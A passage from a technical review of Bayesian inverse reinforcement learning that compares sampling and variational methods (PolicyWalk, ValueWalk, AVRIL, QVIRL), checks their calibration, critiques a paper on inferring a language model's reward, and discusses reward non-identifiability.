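2. Pick a neighbouring vector on the grid at random.
3. Compute what each action would be worth under the new rewards if the agent followed the current policy afterwards. With the policy fixed, this only takes linear equations.
4. If some action now beats the one in the policy, update the policy. The old policy is usually nearly right, so a few rounds of improvement are enough.
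5. Accept or reject the new vector with the probability above, and go back to step 2.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps if the prior is uniform over rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, with Rmax of order 1/N. This would be a valuable guarantee because, as they point out, proofs of rapid mixing are rare.

The proof relies on an older result about walks on nearly concave functions. Let f be the logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant. Suppose that f changes by at most L times the largest change in any single reward, and that between any two points it never falls more than b below the straight line joining them. The number of steps is then at most of order

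$$N^2 R_{\max}^2 L^2 \, e^{2b} \log(1/\varepsilon), \qquad b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

No computer could run as many steps as the theorem's bound allows, because the bound includes the factor e^{2b}. With 64 states, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, b is 2,560 and e^{2b} has more than 2,200 digits. With Rmax = 1/64, as the theorem requires, b is still 40. The polynomial part of the bound is then about 1.6 million, and e^{2b} multiplies it by 5.5 × 10³⁴. The bound still counts as polynomial in N because e^{2b} does not grow with N when Rmax shrinks as 1/N.

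The proof also uses N for the number of observed choices, but f has one term per choice, not one per state. With 640 observed choices in the same 64 states, b would be 400.

Ramachandran and Amir say that small rewards are not really a restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards does change the choice model. Suppose the garden has 64 squares and every reward is divided by 640, so that the door's 10 becomes 1/64. The difference in value between the path and the lawn shrinks from 0.9 to 0.0014. At β = 2, a person who minds the lawn now takes the path on 50.07% of trips instead of 86%. Five trips by the path raise the probability of the lawn-minder from 50% to only 50.2%, instead of 94%. This posterior is easy to sample because it is almost the same as the prior. Multiplying β by 640 would make the person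 as careful as before, but b depends on the product of β and Rmax, so it would rise from 40 to 25,600.

The proof also has a gap. The Boltzmann model divides exp(βQ*) for the chosen action by a sum over all the actions, and this sum depends on the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's posterior formula treats the sum as a constant, and their proof leaves it out. As a result, the formula favours reward functions with high rewards everywhere, whatever the person did. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the task never ends, and every reward goes up by 0.1. Every Q* then goes up by 1, and no choice probability changes. But without the sum, five observations at β = 2 make the higher rewards e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

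PolicyWalk itself works with any distribution, so it is correct if the programmer supplies the full formula. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the sum. Nakata and Arai's *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics* (2020) omits it again from its posterior formula.

The gap can be repaired because Choi and Kim proved that Q* is a convex function of the rewards. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of convex functions is also convex, so subtracting it adds a concave term to f. A concave term never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph, so b is unchanged, and L at most doubles. The corrected theorem is therefore valid, but it still has no practical use.

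The bound is a worst-case upper limit on the number of steps PolicyWalk needs to mix. The real number could be far smaller, so none of this is evidence that PolicyWalk mixes slowly. Only experiments can show how slowly it mixes.

### Why these posteriors are hard to sample

Quite different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so a posterior over rewards can have several modes, or separate regions of high probability. This makes sampling difficult because a Markov chain that takes small steps has to cross the region between modes. If every reward function on the way is a million times less probable than those in the modes, the chain may need around a million steps to cross once.

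In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pooled demonstrations from two kinds of simulated expert, one attracted to red objects and one to blue, and had the sampler infer how many kinds there were. A run of 500 sweeps through the data found the two groups and assigned every demonstration correctly. But five of the settings they tried for 300 sweeps gave the same wrong answer of three groups, with the same poor score for the assignments. They concluded that the chain was stuck in an intermediate mode and needed more sweeps to leave it. All the short runs used the same random seed, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right.

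Rewards are also correlated in the posterior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) studies a 3×3 grid in which the expert walks to a corner where the task ends. The corner may have a positive reward, or it may have a mildly negative one that is still better than staying on other squares. Its reward can therefore be negative only if other rewards are negative too. For some pairs of rewards, the posterior forms a narrow ridge with a sharp edge. If two rewards could each vary by 10 but their difference only by 0.1, a random walk that changes one reward at a time would have to move in steps of about 0.1. Because it often doubles back, it would need about 10,000 steps to cover a distance of 10.

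Finally, each step can involve planning. PolicyWalk reuses the old policy, but it still has to solve for the action values at every proposal and sometimes has to find a new policy. Choi and Kim found that the sampler took much longer than a search for the single most probable reward function, and that the difference grew with the number of rewards. They give no results for the sampler on grids with 576 and 1,024 unknown rewards, and they don't explain why.

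### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues' method, ValueWalk, avoids the planning by working backwards. Finding the optimal action values for given rewards is a planning problem, but finding the rewards for given action values takes only a subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the garden, taking the path from the gate is worth 8.1, and being on the path is worth 9. The reward at the gate is therefore 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.

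At each step, ValueWalk proposes a set of action values and uses the formula to compute the matching rewards. It then evaluates the choice model on the action values and the prior on the rewards. It multiplies the prior by a determinant because equal volumes in the space of action values do not correspond to equal volumes in the space of rewards. In practice, leaving out the determinant made little difference to the samples. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues prove that if the walk over action values satisfies detailed balance, so does the resulting walk over rewards. This guarantees the right distribution in the long run, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes.

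The calculation also has a gradient if a smooth approximation replaces the maximum, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the gradient to move the current point like a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable regions are lower. The sampler can then take long steps to points that are still probable, without having most of them rejected.

On the 3×3 grid with 50 demonstration steps, the researchers compared 1,000 samples from ValueWalk with a million from PolicyWalk. They found no statistically significant difference in the distribution of any of the nine rewards. They also measured how many seconds each sampler needed to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw. To separate the two improvements, they also tested a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

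| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take 68 hours to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of 13 of the speedup, and sampling action values accounts for a further factor of 24. PolicyWalk is slow, but it takes far less time than its upper bound allows.

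The agreement between the samplers is good evidence that both were right on this small grid. But the test compared one reward at a time, so it did not check the correlations, and the paper reports no such comparison for the larger grids. ValueWalk is also still slow outside grids. On three control tasks with continuous states, where it sampled the weights of small neural networks, training took 2 to 19 hours.

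In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) do the planning before the sampling. Their method, KD-BIRL, first collects demonstrations from agents with known reward functions. It then estimates how well a candidate reward function explains the expert's behaviour from what agents with similar reward functions did. Mandyam, Li and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations from both the expert and these agents, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the expert's behaviour. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not show that the posterior has the right width for a given amount of data. The width also depends on a bandwidth setting that determines how similar two reward functions must be for one to count as evidence about the other. On a 5×5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the average estimate was clearly wrong in some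 squares.

Mandyam and colleagues also argue that using likelihoods based on Q-values can lead to irrational belief updates, but their counterexample rests on an arithmetic error. They give e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) as 0.39 when it is 0.27, and with the correct value the update goes in the right direction.

### Checking a chain

A user who can't compare a sampler with the true posterior can start several chains from widely separated points. If they have all mixed, they should give the same answer. R-hat, also known as the potential scale reduction factor, measures this for one quantity at a time. For long chains it is approximately

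$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{B}{W}}$$

where B is the variance of the chains' means and W is the average variance within a chain. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree. Suppose a reward has two equally probable modes, at 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1. If one chain stays in each mode, B is 8 and R-hat is 3, which is an obvious warning.

If every chain gets stuck in the same mode, R-hat is 1 and the user sees a posterior with less than half its proper standard deviation. With four chains that are equally likely to end up in either mode, this happens one time in eight. It happens more often if most starting points lead to the same mode. If only 10% lead to the second mode, all four chains miss it 66% of the time, even if it contains half the posterior probability.

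Effective sample size measures how much the samples repeat each other. If ρ_t is the correlation between samples t steps apart, then n samples are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \rho_t}$$

independent ones. When neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99 that decays geometrically, 10,000 samples are worth about 50. This might do for an average, but only two or three of 50 independent samples would fall in the worst 5%.

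Correlation between samples can make Brown and Niekum's regret bound too low. They calculate the bound as if the samples were independent. With 495 samples, their formula gives the 478th smallest regret. If correlation reduced the effective sample size to 50, the same formula with N = 50 would give the largest of the 50 regrets.

Like R-hat, effective sample size can be excellent even when a chain is stuck in one mode, because the chain can still move freely within that mode. Neither measure tests whether the programmed formula is correct, so a sampler that left the sum over actions out of the posterior could pass both and still overestimate every reward.

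Simulation-based calibration, the test from the first section, can catch that error. It ranks the true value among the posterior samples for many simulated people. Their choices come from the full choice model, so if the sampler's rewards are too high, the true rewards will keep getting low ranks. Talts and colleagues describe how to spot other faults in the histogram of ranks. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and spikes at the two ends suggest correlated samples, which users should thin before ranking.

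They also explain why one simulated truth is not enough for a test. A correct program will sometimes produce a posterior far from the truth from unlucky data, and a faulty program may produce a posterior so wide that it includes the truth. Checking coverage at only one interval width can also miss errors. *Generative Modeling* (2025) tested a neural method on a simulated Ebola epidemic, and the ranks for three parameters revealed errors in the posteriors' shape that coverage had missed.

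The ranks should be uniform for any single number computed from the reward function, so the test can cover a policy's return or regret as well as individual rewards. Testing these is useful because a sampler can get each reward's distribution right but the correlations between rewards wrong. Suppose a route crosses four squares whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring discounting, the standard deviation of the total is 2 if the rewards are independent and 4 if they are perfectly correlated. Ranking the total would distinguish these two cases, which look the same when each reward is ranked separately.

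The main obstacle is computing time. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bar of the histogram, so a 20-bar histogram needs 400 simulated people, each with a separate run of the sampler. With 99 effective samples per run on the 144-state grid, the 400 runs would take PolicyWalk 113 days and ValueWalk eight and a half hours, not counting warm-up.

*Learning Optimal and Interpretable Summary Statistics of Galaxy Catalogs with SBI* (2024), which applies the test to astronomy, warns that passing it does not guarantee the true posterior. The test averages over many simulated data sets, so a sampler that passes may still get stuck on the real one. Users therefore also need to check R-hat and effective sample size for the real run.

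### What the papers report

Few papers on Bayesian IRL report these checks, and none of those in the table reports simulation-based calibration.

| Paper | Year | R-hat | Effective sample size | Other evidence about the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | 2007 | No | No | Scatter plots of two rewards in a 16-state problem |
| Choi and Kim | 2011 | No | No | Error of the estimate against computing time |
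| Nakata and Arai | 2020 | No | No | Regret of the learned policy |
| Mandyam and colleagues | 2023 | No | No | Plots of the posterior, and regret |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 2024 | At most 1.01 on the 3×3 grid | On grids, as time per effective sample | Agreement with PolicyWalk |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath | 2026 | No | No | Plot of the number of groups over time |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 2026 | No | No | Coverage on 100 grids |

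Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk's samples with randomly generated reward functions that had led to the same behaviour. This check was sound in principle, but they judged the match by eye, for two rewards in one problem.

Regret is a poor measure of whether a posterior has the right width. Mandyam and colleagues compute it for policies that are each optimal for one reward function sampled from the posterior. This score can improve when the posterior is too narrow, as long as it is centred on a good guess.

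The missing checks matter more when runs are short. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 warm-up steps followed by 200, 500 or 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and kept every other sample. The shortest runs would leave 100 samples, so the worst 5% of the posterior would consist of five reward functions.

The 2026 paper by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues comes closest to simulation-based calibration. It uses ValueWalk's samples as the true posterior when judging faster methods. On 100 simulated grids of 64 states, ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained 88.8% of the true rewards. This is good evidence that the sampler works at that size, although the check covers only one interval width. The simulation also departs slightly from the learner's prior, because it ends the task at the squares with the highest rewards and the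 prior doesn't account for what this reveals about the rewards. This mismatch, rather than the sampler, may explain the small shortfall from 90%. The paper reports neither R-hat nor coverage for the control tasks with continuous states.

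## Do faster approximations keep the uncertainty?

ValueWalk's intervals had nearly the right coverage on small grids, but the method took up to 19 hours on simple control tasks. Researchers who want a posterior for larger problems often use variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The user chooses a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and the computer searches for the member closest to the posterior. This can take minutes instead of hours, but the approximation can only have a shape found in that family.

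### Why treating rewards as independent loses uncertainty

The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence of the approximation q from the posterior. Computing it directly would require P(D), but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,P(r)\big)$$

The first term favours reward functions that explain the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The divergence between q and the posterior is an average over q, so it heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none. It penalises q much less for leaving out a region that the posterior includes.

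The fastest family, known as mean-field, treats all the rewards as independent, but rewards inferred from behaviour rarely are. In the garden example, a trip from the gate is evidence about the difference between the path's reward and the lawn's, so if one is high, the other probably is too. Suppose the exact posterior is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for each reward and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation gives each reward the variance it would have if the other were known, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

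| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the path | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Path plus lawn | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| Path minus lawn | 0.45 | 0.62 |

A 90% interval for the path's reward would contain the true value only 53% of the time. The approximation is even more overconfident about a route that crosses both squares, but it is underconfident about the difference in reward between them, which the trips reveal.

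Changing the measure of closeness does not remove the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when the true distribution has correlations, a mean-field approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix), or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume. For normal distributions, the usual KL divergence matches the precisions, which makes both the variances and the determinant too small. In the garden, an approximation that got both variances right would put the standard deviation of the difference at 1.41 instead of 0.45.

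A measure of overall volume, such as entropy, can also fail to show the loss of uncertainty. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) describes a high-dimensional case in which the entropy per dimension is almost right even though every variance is too small by the same factor.

The underconfidence about differences is an example of a more general result. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in Bayesian linear regression with the usual prior, mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs like the training data and too certain for inputs equally likely to come from any direction. On real regression data with 500 features, shrinking the variances brought predictions on familiar inputs closer to the exact ones, but unfamiliar inputs needed larger variances, often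 larger than the original ones, so no single correction factor would fix both. A system that relied on these variances would ask too many questions about familiar situations and too few about unfamiliar ones.

### AVRIL and its single set of action values

AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method from 2021, was the first to apply variational inference to Bayesian IRL. It has two neural networks. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single estimate Q of the action values. For each observed step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), those action values imply a reward of

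$$\hat r = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Training maximises the sum, over all observed steps, of

$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P) + \lambda \log q(\hat r)$$

The last term is a soft constraint, with strength λ, that makes the implied reward probable under q. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledged that the approach was "theoretically suspect", because action values belong to one reward function and cannot reflect a whole distribution.

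A proper posterior over rewards has to include every set of action values that could explain the behaviour. If the action values and the environment's dynamics are known, the reward follows exactly, so all the real uncertainty about the reward comes from uncertainty about the action values. AVRIL leaves that out. The variance it reports comes from the balance between the prior and the soft constraint, as the objective shows. With a standard normal prior, let q have mean m and variance v at some state. For fixed action values, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

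$$v = 1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda(\hat r - m)^2}{v}$$

When the implied reward is near zero, so is m, and the variance is 1 − λ. Each further visit to the state adds another copy of both terms, so the best v stays the same. At λ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 after one visit and still 0.5 after a thousand. The mean is also wrong, because the prior pulls it towards zero just as strongly no matter how much data there is. For example, at the same λ, an implied reward of 2 gives a mean of 0.55.

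Bajgar and colleagues tried three values of λ on a 3×3 grid where the prior had a standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL roughly returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight states. This collapse happened at values of λ well below 1, presumably because their version of AVRIL, which also covers states without demonstrations, weights the terms differently. They note that the original paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

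Chan and van der Schaar's own tests could not have revealed this. They measured how well AVRIL's policy matched doctors' decisions in intensive care records, where it did better than its competitors, and what returns it earned in control tasks, neither of which depends on the width of the posterior. They also mapped the reward's standard deviation on a small grid, and it was high where there were no demonstrations. But the map was rescaled, so it showed where the uncertainty was greatest, not whether its size was right. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) has since adapted the same kind of objective to language models.

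### QVIRL and its joint distribution

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, puts the distribution over the action values instead. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings have highly correlated action values. These outputs define a joint normal distribution over the action values, and the same subtraction that ValueWalk uses then gives the rewards.

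The correlations between values are essential. Suppose the learner in the garden knows every reward except the door's, which has a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation is then 8.1 for the value of taking the path from the gate and 9 for the value of being on the path. The gate's reward is the first value minus 0.9 times the second. Both values depend on the door in the same way, so the uncertainty cancels and the gate's reward is certain, which is correct because the learner already knows it. Treating the two values as independent would give the gate's reward a standard deviation of 11.5.

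QVIRL still needs approximations. The value of a state is the maximum of several correlated normal variables, which is not normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has approximately the right mean and variance, using a 1961 formula that takes two actions at a time. A simpler version uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean, but it undervalues states where the best action is unclear. For example, the maximum of two independent standard normal variables averages 0.56, but the simpler version gives 0. QVIRL also uses an approximate formula for the probability of the demonstrations. Outside Atari, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

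### The coverage test

Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL and QVIRL with ValueWalk on 100 random 8×8 grids. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and simulated five demonstrations of up to five steps by a person with β = 2. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. They chose λ so that AVRIL matched the reference as closely as possible on ten other grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage it would not have in normal use.

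| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

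AVRIL clearly failed, with coverage of 52.1%. If its posteriors were normal and correctly centred, coverage that low would mean they were less than half as wide as they should have been.

QVIRL's 90.1% coverage is harder to interpret. The learner's prior was the distribution that had generated the rewards, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have had coverage of about 90%. The log density is better evidence of what each method learned. The prior alone would have scored about −2.52 on average, so ValueWalk gained about 0.09 from the demonstrations and QVIRL about 0.08. QVIRL learned nearly as much as ValueWalk, but there was little to learn because five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 squares.

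Coverage averaged over all squares can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, coverage of 95% on 39 unvisited squares and 82% on 25 visited ones would average 90%, and the paper does not report coverage separately for the two groups. The last row of the table is also concerning, because QVIRL's predicted action probabilities differed from ValueWalk's by 0.207 on average, meaning that about a fifth of the probability was on different actions. AVRIL's difference was only slightly larger.

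QVIRL also used the correct value of β, so the test shows that its computation is accurate enough for good coverage of single rewards on grids of this size. The test does not evaluate the prior or the choice model.

### Planning with the approximate posteriors

In a more demanding test, Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to compute two policies, one that maximised the average return and one that maximised the CVaR over the worst 10% of reward functions. They scored the policies under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the score of the best policy for the true reward.

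| Policy | True return | Average return under ValueWalk's posterior | CVaR under ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's posterior, caution lowered average return by 4.4 points and improved the worst cases by 2.2. With QVIRL's, it lowered average return by 16.8 points and improved the worst cases by 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3. The cautious QVIRL policy avoided the wrong risks. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A possible cause is that many of the exact posteriors over rewards in their 3×3 experiment had a longer tail on the low side, which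 a normal distribution cannot have. CVaR also depends on how rewards along a route vary together, which coverage of single rewards does not test.

QVIRL did better at choosing questions, which only requires ranking them well. On the grids, requesting the demonstrations expected to be most informative about the reward improved the policy almost as fast with QVIRL's posterior as with ValueWalk's. With AVRIL's posterior, the policy stopped improving after ten questions.

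### Larger environments

Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), Highway (a motorway driving simulator), and the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. They measured the returns of the learned policies and the probability each method gave to held-out expert actions. QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the competing methods on Lunar Lander and Highway, and its Atari scores were close to those of the strongest competitor. The researchers did not report the coverage of reward intervals in any of these environments, although the simulators have known rewards, and they had no ValueWalk results there for comparison.

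QVIRL's Atari predictions are less impressive than its scores. Its log-likelihood for expert actions was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, better than every competitor's. But if these figures are averages per action, as in the tests on Lunar Lander and Highway, guessing uniformly among each game's six actions would do better, at −1.79.

There is also a specific reason why the coverage on grids may not carry over. On a grid, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the data and the prior. In continuous environments, QVIRL computes the KL divergence from the prior on small batches of states and multiplies it by an adjustable weight. Giving the prior a weight of w instead of 1 changes the target from P(D | r)P(r) to

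$$P(D \mid r)^{1/w}\,P(r)$$

At w = 0.25, the learner treats each demonstration as if it had seen it four times. With plenty of data, this halves the posterior's standard deviation. If a user tunes w for high returns, there is no reason to expect the posterior to have the right width.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use variational inference to infer the reward a language model was trained on. They first train a model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then pair short completions from the trained model with ones from the original, and treat the trained model's as preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features φ taken from the language model's internal states. The weights have a normal prior, the Bradley-Terry model links them to the preferences, and a mean-field normal distribution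 approximates the posterior.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward picked the preferred completion in 75.2% of pairs, with an ECE of 0.043. The ECE was 0.094 when the inferred reward was used to classify single texts as toxic or not. Part of this calibration comes from Platt scaling, which fits a curve to make predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Scaling can correct overconfident predictions without changing the posterior over the weights, so a low ECE after scaling is not evidence that the posterior has the right width.

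The figures for pairs are also inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so each prediction on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.25 to the sum. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score must be at least 0.062, but Bou and colleagues report 0.053. The accuracy and the Brier score therefore cannot have been computed from the same predictions on the same pairs, and it is unclear which predictions were used for the ECE.

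Their main evidence of reduced ambiguity is the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for a mean-field posterior is the sum of the log variances. It was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 when they split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They conclude that sequential updating effectively eliminates non-identifiability. But with 2,048 features, a fall of 701 makes the typical weight's standard deviation only 16% smaller.

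Splitting the data cannot make an exact posterior narrower. For two batches D₁ and D₂,

$$P(r \mid D_1, D_2) \propto P(D_2 \mid r)\,\big[P(D_1 \mid r)\,P(r)\big]$$

and the product is the same whether the learner multiplies everything at once or in stages. The paper's appendix on this comparison does not specify whether the single round used all the data or only a fifth. If it used a fifth, the extra data could explain most of the fall: with a prior variance of 1 and equally informative pairs, five times the data would take the log-determinant from −196 to about −830. If it used all the data, the exact posteriors would be identical, and the difference must come from the approximation or the optimisation. The sequential version had 15,000 optimisation steps in total, and a single round normally had 3,000. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same in both versions, at 76.0% for the single round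 and 75.2% for the sequential one.

Bou and colleagues also propose that if the posterior expands from one round to the next, this is a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model. In their model this cannot happen when the optimisation succeeds. Setting the derivative of the variational objective to zero gives, for the variance of weight i and apart from a constant scale factor,

$$\frac{1}{v_i^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{v_i^{\text{old}}} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\Delta\phi_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

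where Δφᵢ is the difference between the two texts in feature i and P is the predicted probability of the preference. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so the variance cannot rise, whatever the labels are. Random labels would keep P close to 50%, where P(1 − P) is largest, and would tend to shrink the posterior faster than consistent ones.

The paper's other headline figure is a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model reliably flags inputs where its reward cannot be trusted. But in a linear model the variance is

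$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i^2$$

Doubling every feature quadruples the variance. Because the features are standardised, texts far from the training data have large features and therefore large variances. This would be almost as true of the prior, or of a posterior learned from random labels. The variance does not depend on whether the reward is right, so a reward model that had learned to penalise harmless medical terms would still have a low variance on any medical text that resembled its training data.

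The variance can still detect unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance separated the altered cases from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posterior mean reached about 0.7 at best, and the toxicity classifier stayed below 0.6. They did not test the distance from the training data, which would probably do about as well, given the correlation of 0.989. Odgers and colleagues' result is also a concern, because a mean-field posterior over a linear reward tends to understate the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs like these. Their proof is for regression, so it applies only approximately to preferences.

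Finally, Bou and colleagues trained language models on the inferred reward. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and were about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original classifier. Bou and colleagues credit the narrower posterior for this improvement, but training used only the posterior mean, so the posterior's width had no effect. The later means were better because they were based on more data.

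Researchers could test the width of the mean-field posterior directly with fairly little compute. They could run simulation-based calibration, using simulated preferences between real pairs of completions. Since the reward is linear in fixed features, they could also compare the mean-field posterior with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, without solving a planning problem at each step.

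## How much of the posterior comes from the prior?

Better computation brings an approximation closer to the exact posterior, but the exact posterior still depends on the prior, which is the designer's guess. In the coverage test on 8×8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the right prior, and at least 39 of the 64 squares had no demonstrations. If the learner had assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 for the rewards instead of the true 3, its 90% interval for a square it had learned nothing about would have contained the true reward only 59% of the time, even with a perfect sampler.

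Squares whose rewards the learner is unsure of can dominate a decision even when the prior is right. Under ValueWalk's posterior, the policy that was truly best in these grids averaged only 64, and −4 over the worst tenth of cases, while the policy chosen using ValueWalk averaged 112. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the best policy does nothing to avoid these uncertain squares.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

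More demonstrations would eventually reach those squares. Other gaps never close, because different reward functions predict exactly the same data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

Scaling is the simplest case. Doubling every reward leaves the same actions optimal, so a learner that sees only perfect choices cannot find the scale. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing if the task never ends, because it raises every policy's return equally. Potential shaping is more general. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

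$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The intermediate terms cancel along any route, so every return from s falls by Φ(s). This reduction is the same for every action available in s, so choices between them stay the same. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

Suppose a woman moves between a kitchen and a study, with γ at 0.9. Setting Φ to 0 for the kitchen and 10 for the study turns the first of these reward functions into the second:

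| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to study | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the study | 1 | 0 |
| Study to kitchen | 0 | −10 |

Under the first reward function, she enjoys being in the study. Under the second, she enjoys arriving, hates leaving and gets nothing from being there. At β = 2, both predict that she leaves the kitchen 86% of the time and stays in the study 98% of the time. But if a robot decides where she starts the day, the right choice depends on which is correct. Starting in the kitchen is worth 9 under both, while starting in the study is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second.

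Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined. Leaving aside transitions that never occur, their main results are:

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling and potential shaping |
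| Boltzmann choices with a known β | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | None |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, and in some environments more |

Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes depends on how much better one option is. The learner can infer the size of that difference only if it knows β, which sets how reliably people choose the better option, since doubling the rewards and halving β changes no prediction. When annotators compare language model answers, they compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also changes no prediction.

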